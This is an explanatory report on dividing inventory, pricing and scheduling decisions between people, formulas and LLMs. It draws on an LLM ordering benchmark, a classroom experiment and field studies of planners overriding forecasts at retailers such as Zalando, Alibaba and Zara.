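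The score is the profit earned divided by the profit from meeting all demand immediately with nothing left over. An overall loss counts as zero. A score of 1 is often impossible because some orders arrive late or never arrive.

The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash by type of delivery, averaged over the synthetic and H&M problems. In the problems with unreliable delivery, orders take one to three weeks or get lost.

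| How the order is set | Immediate delivery | Four-week delay | Unreliable delivery | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.751 | 0.429 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
| LLM alone | 0.785 | 0.346 | 0.353 | 0.494 |
| LLM estimates demand, formula sets the order | 0.820 | 0.442 | 0.241 | 0.501 |
| Formula advises, LLM sets the order | 0.796 | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.538 |

The LLM advised by the formula had the best overall score, but only because it did so well when delivery was unreliable. With immediate delivery or a fixed delay, the firm would do better if the LLM estimated demand and the formula set the order. The best way to divide the decision therefore depended on how reliably the supplier delivered, as well as on the abilities of the LLM and the formula.

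Two examples show why. In one problem, the formula recommended ordering nothing because it counted 936 units as on their way. The LLM accounted for several long-overdue shipments, estimated that only 390 units would arrive, and ordered 210. In another problem, demand averaged about 100 a week throughout. After one week of 145, the LLM inferred that demand had risen and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Actual demand was 115 that week and 89 the week after.

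The LLM also responded too little to costs. Baek and colleagues compared problems with a critical fractile of 0.50 and problems with one of 0.95, which calls for more spare stock. At the higher fractile, the share of weeks with stock left over was 12.7 percentage points higher for the formula but only 2.8 points higher for the LLM alone. When the LLM received the formula's advice and made the final decision, the increase was 6.9 points, which was closer to the formula's but still too small.

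These results also depend on the model. Grok 4.1 Fast showed a similar pattern and scored 0.514 overall with the formula's advice. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.461 with the advice and 0.460 without it, apparently because it mostly ignored the formula. All three are older models by late 2026.

### Adding a person

The classroom experiment tested three ways of involving people. The 69 participants played up to three ordering games, one each for swimwear, a blazer and trousers, and completed 187 games in total. Baek and colleagues randomly assigned the three ways so that each participant would use a different one for each product. They also ran the formula and the LLM on the same games without people.

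| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mode A: the formula advises and the person decides | 0.466 |
| Mode B: the formula and the LLM advise and the person decides | 0.534 |
| Mode C: the LLM decides and the person can give guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| LLM advised by the formula, without a person | 0.482 |

After adjusting for differences between participants and between products, mode B scored 0.068 higher than mode A and 0.072 higher than mode C (p < 0.001 for both). Mode B also beat the LLM alone, whereas the 2024 meta-analysis found an average loss from combining people and AI.

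The comparison between modes B and C is the most useful for a firm deciding how to share authority, because people worked with the same LLM in both. People added value when they could change each order. When they could only give general guidance, the average score was slightly below the LLM's score without them, though that gap could be due to chance. Baek and colleagues caution that a stronger model, more frequent guidance or a better way of turning instructions into orders could narrow the difference or reverse it.

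The participants made sensible changes. They often adjusted orders after a spike in demand, ordered fewer blazers in summer and ordered more trousers when shipments kept disappearing. Baek and colleagues conclude that people contributed the same kind of judgement as the LLM but made partly different mistakes, so each could correct some of the other's.

### How many people really gained

People using an LLM can score higher on average than both the people alone and the LLM alone, even when no individual does better than the better of their own orders and the LLM's. Suppose an LLM scores 0.50 on its own, a weak player scores 0.40 and a strong player scores 0.60. With the LLM available, the weak player copies it and scores 0.50, while the strong player ignores it and still scores 0.60. The players' average rises from 0.50 to 0.55, although the weak player only matched the LLM and the strong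 player only matched their own score without it.

A person truly gains from the LLM only if their score with it exceeds both their own score without it and the LLM's score alone. Baek and colleagues could not observe this because nobody played the same game both with and without the LLM. Instead, they used the results of two separate groups to calculate the minimum share of people who gained.

For each person in the group that played without the LLM, the benchmark is the higher of their own score and the LLM's. These benchmarks can be compared with the scores of the group that had the LLM at any threshold, such as 0.50. If 80% of people have a benchmark of 0.50 or less and 70% score above 0.50 with the LLM, the two shares add up to 150%. Assuming both groups represent the same population, at least 50% of people must therefore meet both conditions, which means they score above their benchmark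 when they have the LLM.

Baek and colleagues write this as

share who gain ≥ F_a(t) - F_b(t),

where F_a(t) is the share of benchmarks at or below a score t, and F_b(t) is the share of scores with the LLM at or below t. In the example, this is 0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5. The inequality holds for every t, so they try all of them and keep the largest result. The method needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution, and nobody could guarantee a higher share from the two distributions alone.

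| Product | Average gain over the benchmark (95% confidence interval) | Minimum share who gained (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Swimwear | 0.048 (0.004 to 0.091) | 60.5% (36.0% to 80.5%) |
| Blazer | -0.012 (-0.037 to 0.009) | 30.2% (12.0% to 58.0%) |
| Trousers | 0.022 (-0.034 to 0.074) | 35.9% (15.6% to 66.0%) |

The average gain was statistically significant only for swimwear. For the blazer, the estimates suggest that at least 30% of people gained even though the average effect was a slight loss.

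The minimum shares are less certain than they look. Each one compares two groups of about 21 people, and the method takes the largest gap between them. Small samples nearly always show some gap. Even if the LLM made no difference, the largest gap between two groups of 21 would average up to about 17 percentage points, so it means little that all three intervals exclude zero. The swimwear result is hard to explain by chance, but the other two are much less secure. Luck may also have pushed some people over the benchmark, since each person played a game once, while the LLM's score is an average of 100 runs.

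The experiment does not show how professional planners would perform, because the participants were in a classroom and the game had no effect on their grades. It also used only three products, which is very few given how much the results varied between them. The people "without AI" still had the formula's advice.

### How strong was the machine alone?

Whether a combination counts as an improvement depends on the quality of the machine it is compared with. InventoryBench's *Leaderboard* accepts new methods, but newer LLMs had not changed the standings by September 2026. *SabreAgent* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) listed ten public results at that time. All came from the original formula and the three LLMs that Baek and colleagues had tested, and the best score was still 0.538. The new system that Liu and colleagues built at the Chinese retailer JD.com scored 0.631.

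Most of that improvement came from better conventional methods. Without an LLM, the system scored 0.618. It learned which forecasting methods worked best as demand data came in, and it used the stock records to work out within a week whether an order had been lost. Even a single fixed stock target for each problem, chosen with hindsight, scored 0.589, higher than all ten public results.

The formula in the original study was therefore a weak baseline. A better formula can do some of what the LLM added, such as detecting lost shipments, without an LLM. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that statistical extensions could improve the formula, but argue that no single standard method handles every pattern in the benchmark.

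Liu and colleagues also used an LLM to help design the system before use. The LLM read product descriptions and drew up seasonal sales curves, such as higher demand for coats in winter. It also proposed changes to the ordering rules, most of which failed an automated test on simulated data. These contributions raised the score by 0.014. Once in use, the system set orders without consulting an LLM. The design work took 674 calls to the LLM, compared with 64,200 to consult it once for every order in the benchmark.

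They then let the LLM adjust each order as well, on a sample of 124 problems. The score fell by 0.030 for H&M products with a four-week delay and rose by 0.010 for H&M products with unreliable delivery. The changes in the other four groups were small enough to be due to chance. Letting the LLM adjust every order was thus most useful where supply was least predictable, as in the original study, but it improved a strong system far less than a weak one.

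The score of 0.631 may overstate how well the system would do elsewhere. Liu and colleagues designed it around the benchmark's simplified setting, in which ordering is free and the software receives demand data even when the shelf is empty. Two of their design choices also used information from the test problems. They reported no results for the three classroom games, so it is unknown whether people with an LLM would still beat a machine this good. A firm that wants to know what its planners add should compare them with the best ordering system it could realistically run, which may be much better than the one it has.

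## When people's changes to machine advice help and when they hurt

In the classroom ordering game, people improved on the machine's orders, but they weren't running a real shop. Studies of working planners, buyers and store managers found more mixed results. In a large experiment at a car-parts retailer, people's overrides lowered profit by 5.77%. In another, at a spare-parts chain, people's changes to the forecast raised profit by 4.92%. The software in these field studies ranges from simple averages of past sales to machine-learning models, and most of it predates LLM-based planning tools. The effects may differ in size with newer systems, though the habits behind them probably carry over.

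### What a change is worth

Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100, a planner raises the forecast to 130, and customers buy 120. The software was out by 20 and the planner by 10, so the change was worth 10 units:

value of the change = |software's forecast - actual| - |planner's forecast - actual| = 20 - 10 = 10.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, divide this difference by actual demand to compare products that sell in thousands with products that sell in dozens. Here the improvement is 8.3%. They subtract in the opposite order, so improvements are negative in their tables.

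A planner who correctly expects demand to rise can still make the forecast worse by raising it too far. If customers had bought 110, the software's forecast of 100 would have been out by 10 and the planner's forecast of 130 by 20. The planner's change improves the forecast only if sales exceed 115, halfway between the two. A small change can help only a little, even when the reason for it is good. Moving the forecast from 100 to 102 can remove at most 2 units of error, and it still takes the planner's time.

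A change can also make the forecast less accurate but increase profit. In the ordering example, each unit sold earns 4 and each leftover costs 1. Suppose the planner raises the forecast from 100 to 130, the firm orders the forecast amount, and customers want 110. An order of 100 earns 400, while an order of 130 earns 440 - 20 = 420, even though 100 was the closer forecast. The planner's change increases profit when demand is above 106, but improves accuracy only when demand is above 115. Someone who always forecasts a little high may therefore be taking a sensible precaution. But ordering software usually adds spare stock for the same reason, so if the planner also builds it into the forecast, the firm pays for the precaution twice.

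Forecasts are the easiest decisions to study because the software's original number stays on file, so an analyst can score both it and the manager's revised number against the same sales. Orders and staff rotas are harder to study because once a manager has changed one, nobody sees what the software's version would have earned. To find out, a firm has to leave some of the software's decisions unchanged, chosen at random, and few firms have done so.

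### Forecasts in four companies

In the classic study of changes to forecasts, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. People's changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four. Larger changes tended to help more, smaller ones often reduced accuracy, and increases were much less likely to help than decreases.

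According to the 2006 working paper on this research, three of the companies made drugs, food and household products and forecast monthly, while the other was a retailer that forecast weekly. Their software was simple even for its time and mostly used variants of exponential smoothing, which averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. Forecasting, marketing, sales and production staff then met to agree the final number. The food company changed 92% of its forecasts and the retailer about 9%.

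The table shows the average error, as a percentage of actual demand, for the nearly 13,000 forecasts that people changed. The last column shows the error from using the previous period's sales as the forecast.

| Forecasts that people changed | Software's forecast | After the change | Repeating the last period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
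| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

Lowering a forecast made it much more accurate, but raising it increased the average error, most of all at the retailer, where the error doubled. When the manufacturers raised forecasts, their median error fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%, so a minority of very large mistakes must have pushed up the average. The last column shows that, at the retailer, copying last week's sales would have been more accurate than either the software or the staff. Fildes and colleagues suspect that staff there were often reacting to a poor formula instead of using special knowledge of the market.

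They also counted how often changes went in the right direction, and called a change large if it was above the median for its company and direction.

| Type of change | Manufacturers | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Small increase | 55% | 36% |
| Large increase | 74% | 61% |
| Small decrease | 63% | 77% |
| Large decrease | 79% | 82% |

Large and small changes probably differ because people make smaller changes when they are less sure. A planner who knows that a supermarket has booked a promotion makes a big change, while one who has a vague feeling about next month makes a small one. The size of a change is then a rough sign of how good the planner's information is, but not a guarantee, because the forecasts also became more biased as the changes grew.

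At the manufacturers, a third of the changes made in the period after a mistaken one were also in the wrong direction, and for increases the figure was 43%. Such repeated mistakes should have been rare if the planners had been right about events and wrong only about when they would happen.

The evidence against increases is stronger than the evidence for decreases. The "actual" figures are records of sales, and a low forecast can hold sales down. If the software forecasts 100, a planner cuts this to 80 and the shop stocks only 80, it will sell 80 even if customers wanted 100. The planner's cut then looks perfectly accurate in the records, even though it caused a shortage. Spare stock reduces this distortion but does not remove it. Percentage errors also make a forecast that is too high look worse than one that is too low by the same amount. A forecast of 100 is 100% out if sales are 50, while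 a forecast of 50 is 50% out if sales are 100. Neither problem can explain why half of the retailer's increases went in the wrong direction. The retailer had extra stock of those products, and customers still bought less than the software had predicted.

### Do people add more to better software?

Later studies suggest that people still tended to raise forecasts after better software arrived. In *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023) examined six data sets from different industries. Only about half of the changed forecasts were more accurate and less biased than the originals, and decreases again did better than increases.

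The largest study of machine-learning forecasts is *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022). The researchers obtained 30 million forecasts for 2019 from an AI provider and a large European grocer, each for one product in one shop on one day. On average, planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate. *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, an account from KLU, the logistics university where the research was based, attributes inaccurate changes to the planners' optimism.

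Across millions of forecasts, the planners' changes had almost no effect on accuracy on average, though many may have helped and as many may have hurt. This suggests that the grocer could have saved its planners' time without losing accuracy. It also fits the earlier point about information overlap. People have less to add to a machine-learning system that already uses prices, weather and planned promotions than they did to exponential smoothing, which used only past sales.

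In both studies, planners chose which forecasts to change instead of being assigned changes at random, so the studies compare each changed forecast with the software's original for the same product. This is a fair test of accuracy, but it can't show how the changes affected profit, which depends on how the firm used the forecast.

### Which products to keep on the shelf

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. A US retailer of replacement car parts had built a tool that used local car registrations, weather and sales history to flag slow-selling products for removal from particular stores. The retailer's buyers, whom it called merchants, could veto a removal, and did so more than half the time, according to George Mason University, where Kushwaha taught.

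To learn whether the vetoes made sense, the company ran a 12-month experiment on more than 30,000 products. For each product that the tool had flagged in enough stores, the company followed the tool in about 15% of those stores, chosen at random, and let the merchants' decision stand in the rest. Because this compared stores selling the same product, differences in sales between products did not distort the results. The main analysis covers 4,397 products that the tool had flagged in at least 30 stores.

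The merchants' overrides reduced profit on the flagged products by 5.77%. For products in their growth stage (those new to the market), the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most car parts are mature or in decline, and the tool did better on those.

The merchants' average loss therefore depends on the retailer's mix of growth and older products. The estimates imply that an override on a growth product gained roughly three times as much as an override on an older one lost. If about a quarter of the flagged products had been in their growth stage, the merchants would have broken even overall. The average loss is also less certain than the gain on growth products. The loss was statistically significant at the 5% level if holding stock for a year cost 20% of a product's value, but only at the 10% level if it cost 30%. The gain held up under both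 assumptions.

The merchants seem to have done well on new products because they knew things the tool had no data on. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. Parts makers can therefore see which components are failing long before an independent retailer sells any. Merchants said in interviews that they talked with suppliers about this all the time. Once a part has sold for a few years, the tool has that information too, and the merchant no longer has an advantage.

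### New products can give the opposite result

An experiment on forecasts found almost the reverse of the rule that people should handle new products and software should handle old ones.

For *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) worked with a multinational consumer goods maker that supplied one of China's largest online retailers. The forecasting software combined a neural network with ARIMA, a standard statistical method for predicting a series from its own past values. Each forecast went through six steps, including estimating each region's share of demand and weighing the supplier's own forecast against the retailer's.

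The company randomly assigned 1,888 products to three arrangements for 50 weeks. For 873 products, the software did everything. For 746, people could intervene in two of the six steps. For the other 269, people took part in all six. The last group was smallest because the team of 15 forecasters could not handle more. The table shows average errors in the final week. Products count as new if they had launched within the previous six months.

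| Who makes the forecast | New products, two weeks ahead | Established products, two weeks ahead | New products, 13 weeks ahead | Established products, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.81 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 1.59 |
| People in two steps | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 1.35 |
| People in all six steps | 1.99 | 0.55 | 2.23 | 0.78 |

For new products, involving people in every step more than doubled the forecast error, both two and thirteen weeks ahead. For established products, people helped, and the best amount of involvement depended on how far ahead the forecast was. Two weeks ahead, intervening in two steps cut the error by nearly two-fifths, while intervening in all six made no clear difference. Thirteen weeks ahead, the most involvement gave the best result. Revilla and colleagues argue that people mistake noise for a pattern when a product has little history, but can spot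 unusual events when its history is long and stable.

The experiment has weak points. The group with the most human involvement probably contained only about 70 new products, since new products made up 27% of the sample. The results come from one week in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when past sales were an unusually poor guide to demand. The two-week figures are ordinary percentage errors, so 0.50 means the forecast was out by half of actual demand. The paper defines the 13-week measure much less clearly, so those columns are harder to trust.

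What people knew is probably the best explanation for the contrast with the car-parts experiment. The merchants had talked to suppliers who could already see demand for a new part. The forecasters in China used software that already had much of the early information about a new product, because it received the retailer's demand signals and promotions calendar. The tasks also differed. A merchant only had to judge whether a part was worth keeping, while a forecaster had to estimate the next fortnight's sales, and someone can know that a product will sell without knowing how many units.

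### Changing the forecast instead of the decision

The merchants in the car-parts experiment overrode the tool's final decision. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* tested what happened when merchants at a spare-parts chain could instead change the demand forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate how much to stock. Letting them do so raised profit by an average of 4.92% compared with leaving everything to the software.

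This is the clearest field result in favour of human intervention, because it comes from a large experiment that measures profit and compares people with automation. Intervening at this point may work better for the same reason that entering the promotion into the software worked better than replacing its order. The merchant supplies a view on demand, and the software still calculates the spare stock.

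One experiment looked at whether to remove slow-selling products and the other at how much stock to hold, and they used different software. The gap between a loss of 5.77% and a gain of 4.92% therefore doesn't measure how much better it is to change forecasts than decisions. A direct test would use the same products and algorithm, and let some merchants change the forecast and others change the final quantity.

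### When stores should order, and how much

*The Value of Auto-Replenishment*, a field experiment on a system that orders stock for shops, found that store managers kept putting off orders when the system recommended placing one and rushed to order when it did not. When they followed a recommendation to order, they tended to increase the quantity.

Increasing an order can fail to make up for delaying it, because stock can run out before the delivery arrives. Suppose a shop sells 10 units a day, deliveries take three days, and the system orders when stock falls to 40. The delivery arrives with 10 units still on the shelf. If the manager waits two days, stock is down to 20 when the order goes out, so the shop has nothing to sell on the last day before delivery and loses about 10 sales. Doubling the order doesn't prevent those lost sales, and may leave the shop with too much stock for the rest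 of the month.

The managers also misjudged when to trust the system. They overrode it more when its predictions were precise and following it was most valuable. They were more inclined to go along with it when demand was unstable, its predictions were least precise, and their own judgement could have helped most. The study calls this a "compliance trap" and suggests it happens because people feel able to rely on themselves when a task looks easy and turn to the machine when it looks hard.

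Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* reports that planners made larger changes when the AI performed poorly. It describes a field study with about 575,000 observations at a retailer that was moving to AI forecasts, along with two laboratory experiments. This differs from the earlier finding, but the two may be compatible. When a product is hard to predict, the system may not look incompetent, because the manager finds it hard as well. A run of obvious errors, however, gives people a reason to stop trusting the system. Neither reaction depends on whether the person has useful information about next week's demand.

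### Staff schedules: do better results come from the overrides?

For staff schedules, most of the evidence favours managers' changes. In large retail chains, software forecasts how busy each shop will be and draws up a rota, which the store manager can then edit. *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (Kwon, 2024) includes a study with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo of how managers can raise labour productivity by overriding such an AI tool. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* summarises that work and a 2025 study more cautiously, saying that overrides were "associated with" higher productivity.

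Managers could be helping by treating some of the software's rules as flexible. For example, if the system records that someone cannot work on Tuesday afternoons, the software will never schedule them then, but the manager may know that this person is happy to swap a shift with a week's notice. Many of the final schedules broke recorded availability rules. This gave managers options the software had excluded, but some employees may also have worked hours they had asked not to work.

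The mechanism is plausible, but the association does not show that the overrides caused the improvement. Good managers may both edit more schedules and run better shops. Managers may also have more time to edit in well-staffed weeks, when sales would have been good anyway. Comparing each manager's weeks with and without overrides would address the first problem but not the second. A firm could find out whether overrides caused the improvement by blocking edits to a random selection of schedules, but managers would probably resist, and some of the blocked edits would be needed because of illness or childcare.

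Whether a change appears to help also depends on the outcome measured. If labour productivity means sales per hour worked, a manager can raise it by cutting hours, even when this lowers profit. Suppose a shop sells 5,000 worth of goods with 100 hours of work, or 50 an hour. With 90 hours it sells 4,600, or about 51 an hour. At a wage of 15 and a margin of 40%, the shop saves 150 in wages but loses 160 in margin, so profit falls by 10.

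Frequent overriding does not show whether people's changes help or hurt. Managers at Amazon's warehouses repeatedly overrode an AI labour-planning system because they did not trust it and feared being left with too few workers, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which drew on Business Insider's reporting. They may have been right about the system, or they may have been protecting their own departments in ways that hurt the company.

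The best causal evidence on a similar decision comes from an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where managers normally decide which analyst gets which case. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly assigned analysts to receive lists of cases drawn up either by a manager or by an algorithm. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower with the algorithm. This supports the idea that managers know useful things about their staff, since random assignment rules out the possibility that better managers had better analysts.

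The experiment replaced managers instead of letting them correct the algorithm, so it does not show how overrides would have affected the results. A better algorithm might also have matched the managers. In a separate randomisation, Ferreira and Cermeño León gave some cases a suggested completion date, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. If the effects of the algorithm and the date are additive, an agency that adopted the algorithm to save its managers' time might recover much of the loss by adding a suggested date to each file.

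### Information, and what people do with it

Private information explains most of this pattern. Product age matters because it affects whether people or the software have better information, which is why merchants had the advantage with new products in one experiment and the software had it in another. The size of a change matters because people tend to make larger changes when they have definite information. A general rule such as "let people handle new products" or "allow only large changes" could easily make decisions worse, because it would work only where age or size went with better information.

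Optimism is harder to explain by information alone, because it makes people misuse information they have. A product manager who has spent months on a promotion may be right that sales will rise but far too hopeful about how much. In the four-company data, the manufacturers' increases were in the right direction about two-thirds of the time, but nearly half of those overshot the actual figure.

Some of what looks like optimism may be a response to incentives. Fildes and colleagues cite an earlier study of product managers at a multinational, in which 92% of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts. The bias can also be downward. In a US survey, 70.4% of respondents said they preferred to forecast too low, which makes sense for anyone who earns praise for beating a target. Better information or software would not by itself make such people forecast more honestly.

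Overrides also vary widely, and a firm may be able to identify some of the bad ones before they do harm. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that the price overrides they predicted to be poor did reduce profit.

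## Designing the system for people who will change its advice

Software that recommends an order or a price usually calculates the best decision on the assumption that people will follow it. In practice, adherence, meaning how often or how closely people follow recommendations, is rarely complete. Amazon's warehouse managers, for example, have been bypassing a staffing tool that internal documents projected could save nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs*. A firm can press people to comply, or design the system on the assumption that they sometimes will not.

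### Blocking the overrides that look worst

At Zalando, an algorithm sets most prices and people can override them (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024, *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*). Each week, the algorithm forecasts demand for every product in every country at 15 discount levels. It then chooses discounts of up to 70% that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. It must also stay within guardrails, which are fixed limits such as a maximum price change per week.

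Category managers, who specialise in areas such as men's outdoor sportswear, see the software's prices and can lower them further. They set one discount for all countries, while the software sets a different one for each. These overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profit.

Huelden and colleagues rated each override by the expected difference in profit margin between the manager's price and the algorithm's, which Zalando could already calculate. They then ran two experiments that blocked overrides on randomly chosen groups of similar products. To limit the commercial risk, the first covered only the worst-rated half of overrides, on about 32,000 products in 12 countries. It lasted 15 days, and the managers did not know about it. The second lasted 13 days, covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of rating.

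The table shows the effect of blocking. Figures in brackets could be due to chance.

| Products | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: worst-rated half of overrides | +36% | -65.2% | -60.3% | +236.5% |
| Second experiment: whole assortment | -0.3% | -5.5% | (-3.7%) | (-3.6%) |
| Second experiment: all overridden products | +15% | -39.4% | -38.1% | (-12.7%) |
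| Second experiment: worse-rated half of overrides | +15% | -26.9% | -20.9% | (+10.5%) |
| Second experiment: better-rated half of overrides | +15% | -49.6% | -51.2% | -32.1% |

In the first experiment, blocking the poorly rated overrides raised profit. In the second, blocking all overrides cut revenue on the affected products by more than a third and had no significant effect on profit. The complete ban was a bad idea because the better-rated overrides had been making money, and profit on the products with those overrides fell by almost a third without them (last row).

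The gain of 236.5% is so large because it is a percentage of a very small number. Before blocking, half of the products in that experiment made a profit and half made a loss, so the average profit was close to zero. If a group of products goes from losing 3 on sales of 100 to earning 4 on sales of 40, its profit rises by 7, which is 233% of 3. Huelden and colleagues did not publish the amounts in euros.

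The second experiment found a smaller gain for roughly the same kind of override, 10.5%, which could be due to chance. Its discounts were also shallower, since blocking them raised prices by 15% rather than 36%. Two weeks is also a short time to measure profit, because managers often discount clothes when they have too many, and those left unsold may need an even bigger discount later.

It is surprising that the ratings worked, because they come from the software's own forecasts, and software that has chosen the most profitable price should rate every other price as worse. Huelden and colleagues think the ratings worked because of the guardrails. Sometimes a deep discount is the most profitable option in the forecast but the guardrails forbid it, and a manager then independently chooses the same discount. This agreement between forecast and manager makes it safer to exceed the limit. The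 bad overrides seem to come partly from managers setting one discount for every country, and prices did vary more between countries once the experiment blocked those overrides.

A filter like this has a serious weakness because it cannot account for information that only the planner has. In the ordering example, a planner who knows about a promotion raises the order from 117 to 147, which adds 40 to expected profit. The software has no data on the promotion, so it would predict a loss of 19 from this change, but a loss of only 12 when a nervous planner cuts an ordinary order from 117 to 100. A filter that blocked the override with the larger predicted loss would therefore stop the good one and allow the bad one.

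A firm could reduce this risk by holding a poorly rated override and asking the planner for the reason, instead of rejecting it. If the planner enters the promotion, both the forecast and the rating change.

### Predicting what people will do

The software can also predict an override and change its instruction beforehand. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues, 2022) tested this in the warehouses of Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Software there tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to minimize wasted space. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

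Sometimes the packers changed the advice because they had information the software lacked, for example that a coat folds up small enough for a smaller box. At other times, the instructions were too hard or tedious to follow exactly, as when many oddly shaped items had to fit together like a puzzle. In those cases, the packers usually switched to a larger box after losing time on the smaller one.

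The researchers trained a model to predict which packages would end up in a larger box, and the new software prescribed a larger box for those from the start. If the packer would have switched anyway, this uses no extra cardboard and avoids a failed attempt. If the packer would have managed with the small box, it wastes some cardboard. Suppose a failed attempt wastes working time worth 3 units of money, and the larger box costs 1 unit more. If p is the probability that the packer would switch, the larger box is the better instruction when 3p > 1 - p, which means when p is above 25%.

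The experiment ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, with orders randomly assigned to the old or the new software. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports that, among the packages the model picked out, the share moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8% and average packing time fell by 4.5%. In *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, an article from the business school of one of the researchers, Miller (2020) put the potential saving at more than $2.6 million a year. The time saved is worth more than any increase in the cost of boxes.

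Packing time is better evidence than the number of departures, because software can always reduce departures by recommending whatever people were going to do, even if that is a bad idea. Doing so made sense at Alibaba because a packer's reluctance slowed the packing. At Zalando, software that recommended the uniform discounts it predicted managers would choose would have had excellent adherence but lower profits.

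The two kinds of departure also need different treatment. When packers choose a smaller box because a coat folds, the remedy is to record which items fold. The experiment adjusted only for switches to larger boxes, so packers could still use what they knew about folding.

### Changing what people see

Zara's managers often rejected advice that would probably have made them money. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, software that recommended clearance prices raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then began rolling out the software but left the final decision with each country's manager. In the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in countries where a franchise company ran them.

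Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance sales to find out why. Pay was an unlikely reason, because the managers' bonuses rose with revenue, which the software tried to maximise. The managers seemed instead to be following an old rule of thumb. Before the software arrived, they estimated how many weeks the remaining stock would take to sell and cut the price if it would not sell out by the end of the sale.

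That rule clears the shelves but can bring in less money. Suppose a shop could sell 100 coats at 12 each or only 70 of them at 20 each. The lower price earns 1,200 and the higher price earns 1,400, even if the 30 unsold coats are then worthless. A manager who sees stock figures all day will find it hard to accept leaving coats unsold, and the new software displayed the old stock figures prominently.

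The managers' decisions fitted this account. Typically, the software recommended no price cut and the manager cut the price by about 20%. In countries with Zara's own shops, each additional week that the stock would take to sell raised the chance of a manager departing from the advice by 0.9 percentage points. Managers had also habitually merged price groups so that they had fewer decisions to make. Each additional group to price made managers in countries with Zara's own shops 2.6 points more likely to depart from the advice, but made franchise managers 1.5 points less likely.

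In summer 2011, Zara added a revenue score to the screen. The score was the clearance revenue so far divided by what the initial stock would have earned at full price. Adding it had no significant effect on adherence. In summer 2012, Zara added the manager's own score for the same product group in the same week of the previous year. Adherence among franchise managers then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in countries with Zara's own shops.

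A score of 43 means little to a manager who doesn't know whether it is good. Showing last year's score of 47 beside it lets the manager see that something is going wrong. This change is easy to make, and it left the managers as free to ignore the software as before.

The evidence is weaker than in the Zalando and Alibaba experiments, because Zara changed the screen for everyone at once. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca used the managers of Zara's own shops as a comparison group, but those managers saw the new screen as well and had helped design it. If the screen also raised their adherence, the true effect on franchises was larger than 9.5 points. But franchise managers started with much lower adherence and may have been catching up anyway, which would make the true effect smaller.

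Adherence rose by 15.3 points among the franchise managers who had followed the advice least, and fell by 4.7 points among those who had followed it most. Some of these shifts would happen without any change to the screen, because people with unusually low or high figures in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. Revenue scores were better in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but much else could have changed in three years. Even after both changes, average adherence stayed below 70%.

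### Changing what people are asked

Planning screens usually require people to enter a number, such as next week's demand. In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking people a narrower question: how much should the system's forecast be adjusted for information that they have and the system does not use? They call the answer the private information adjustment, and the software uses it as an input to the final forecast.

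The two questions may look equivalent. If the planner expects 130 and the software forecasts 100, the software can work out the adjustment of 30 by subtraction. But to arrive at 130, the planner has to do two things, estimate ordinary demand from the sales history and add the effect of the promotion. People do both with some random error. Suppose the planner's estimate of ordinary demand is typically off by 10 units and the estimate of the promotion by 5. If the errors are independent, the full forecast is typically off by

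√(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2.

An adjustment calculated from that forecast has the same error. A planner who gives only the adjustment is off by 5, and the software estimates ordinary demand, which it does better than the planner. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong use simplified models to prove that asking only for the adjustment has this advantage when people make random errors. In the example, the advantage disappears if the planner reads the sales history without error.

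The question also addresses the habit of always giving the algorithm's prediction the same weight, which Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong describe in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. If asked only for an adjustment, the planner in the ordering example who always goes halfway could answer 0 in an ordinary week and 30 for the promotion. The software would then order 117 in an ordinary week and 147 for the promotion, and profit over ten weeks with one promotion would rise from 3,792 to 3,840.

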